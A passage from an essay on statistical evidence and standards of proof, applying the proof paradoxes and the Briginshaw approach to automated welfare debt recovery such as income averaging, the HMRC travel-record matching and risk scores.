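Enoch and colleagues set aside the problem of choosing a comparison group partly because it also arises when someone calls a witness 70 per cent reliable. Ross notes that one could judge an eyewitness by the record of similar witnesses. A court would then have to choose whether to compare the witness with all witnesses or only with those who saw a bus at night, but it can also question her about what she saw. The philosophers' examples avoid the problem by stipulating the probabilities. *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* (2023) points out that this leaves no room to dispute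 them, whereas real cases usually do.

### Serious allegations and the *Briginshaw* approach

In the Australian case *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a husband sought a divorce on the ground of adultery. Justice Owen Dixon wrote that a court must actually be persuaded that something happened, and can't find it proved by a "mere mechanical comparison of probabilities". The strength of evidence needed depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely it is and how grave the consequences would be. In serious matters, Dixon wrote, "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences" should not be enough.

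The formal standard is still the balance of probabilities. Dixon's requirement of persuasion closely resembles the Massachusetts court's insistence on actual belief, and it weighs against a finding of dishonesty that rests only on a statistic. It still allows some inference, since people seldom admit to lying and courts have to work out intent from circumstances.

A supporter of probabilistic proof could accept that an allegation with a low base rate needs stronger evidence to reach 50 per cent. But whether a claimant will lose her home has no bearing on whether she lied, so the seriousness of the consequences can matter only as a reason to be more careful, by raising the threshold or requiring better evidence.

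The penalty on Amato would have been hard to defend under this approach because it rested on two indirect inferences. The first was about her fortnightly pay, and the second, about her state of mind, depended entirely on the first.

### Averages, travel records and accurate scores

Income averaging fails on either side of the philosophers' dispute. To turn an average into a probability, someone would have to measure how often people with a given yearly total earn about the same amount every fortnight. The Australian department hadn't done this when it adopted the scheme, and Whiteford later found that few recipients had steady incomes. Averaging therefore fails even for someone who accepts probability as proof, and Thomson, Enoch and Smith would each reject it for their own reasons. Michigan's findings of fraud from missing replies fail in the same way.

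HMRC's pilot came closer to the philosophers' examples, because 61 per cent of the families whose payments it stopped were ineligible, so any one of them was more likely than not to be ineligible. On the simplest version of the probability view, HMRC could have ended all their claims on the match alone. The same approach would have gone badly wrong in the rollout, where HMRC found only about 38 per cent of the families ineligible. The pilot's figure came from one process and one group of travellers, and both had changed by then.

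The dispute could decide a case when a risk score is accurate and carefully tested, but even then much depends on what the score predicts. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 900 have been overpaid. Each flag is 90 per cent likely to be right, but the agency still has to establish how much each person owes. If 550 of them owe at least 300, each is more likely than not to owe that much, and someone who accepts probability as proof might let the agency demand 300 from everyone. The agency would then be demanding too much from the other 450, including 100 who owe nothing.

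For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a parent still lives in the country, a score of 90 per cent would meet the probability test directly. But even someone who cares mainly about accuracy has a good reason to look further when better evidence is easy to get. If an agency flagged 1,000 people with that score, 100 would be flagged wrongly. If phone calls to families or schools cleared 90 of those 100 and misled the agency about nobody else, 99 per cent of its decisions would be right instead of 90 per cent.

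The accounts disagree about what to do when no more evidence can be found, for instance because an employer has closed and the payslips are gone. A supporter of probability would decide the case on the score. On the other accounts the score isn't proof, so the side with the burden of proof loses. That side is the agency if it is trying to recover money, so the agency in the example would give up 900 genuine debts to avoid 100 false ones. An agency can often avoid this problem by checking a claim while the employer still has the records.
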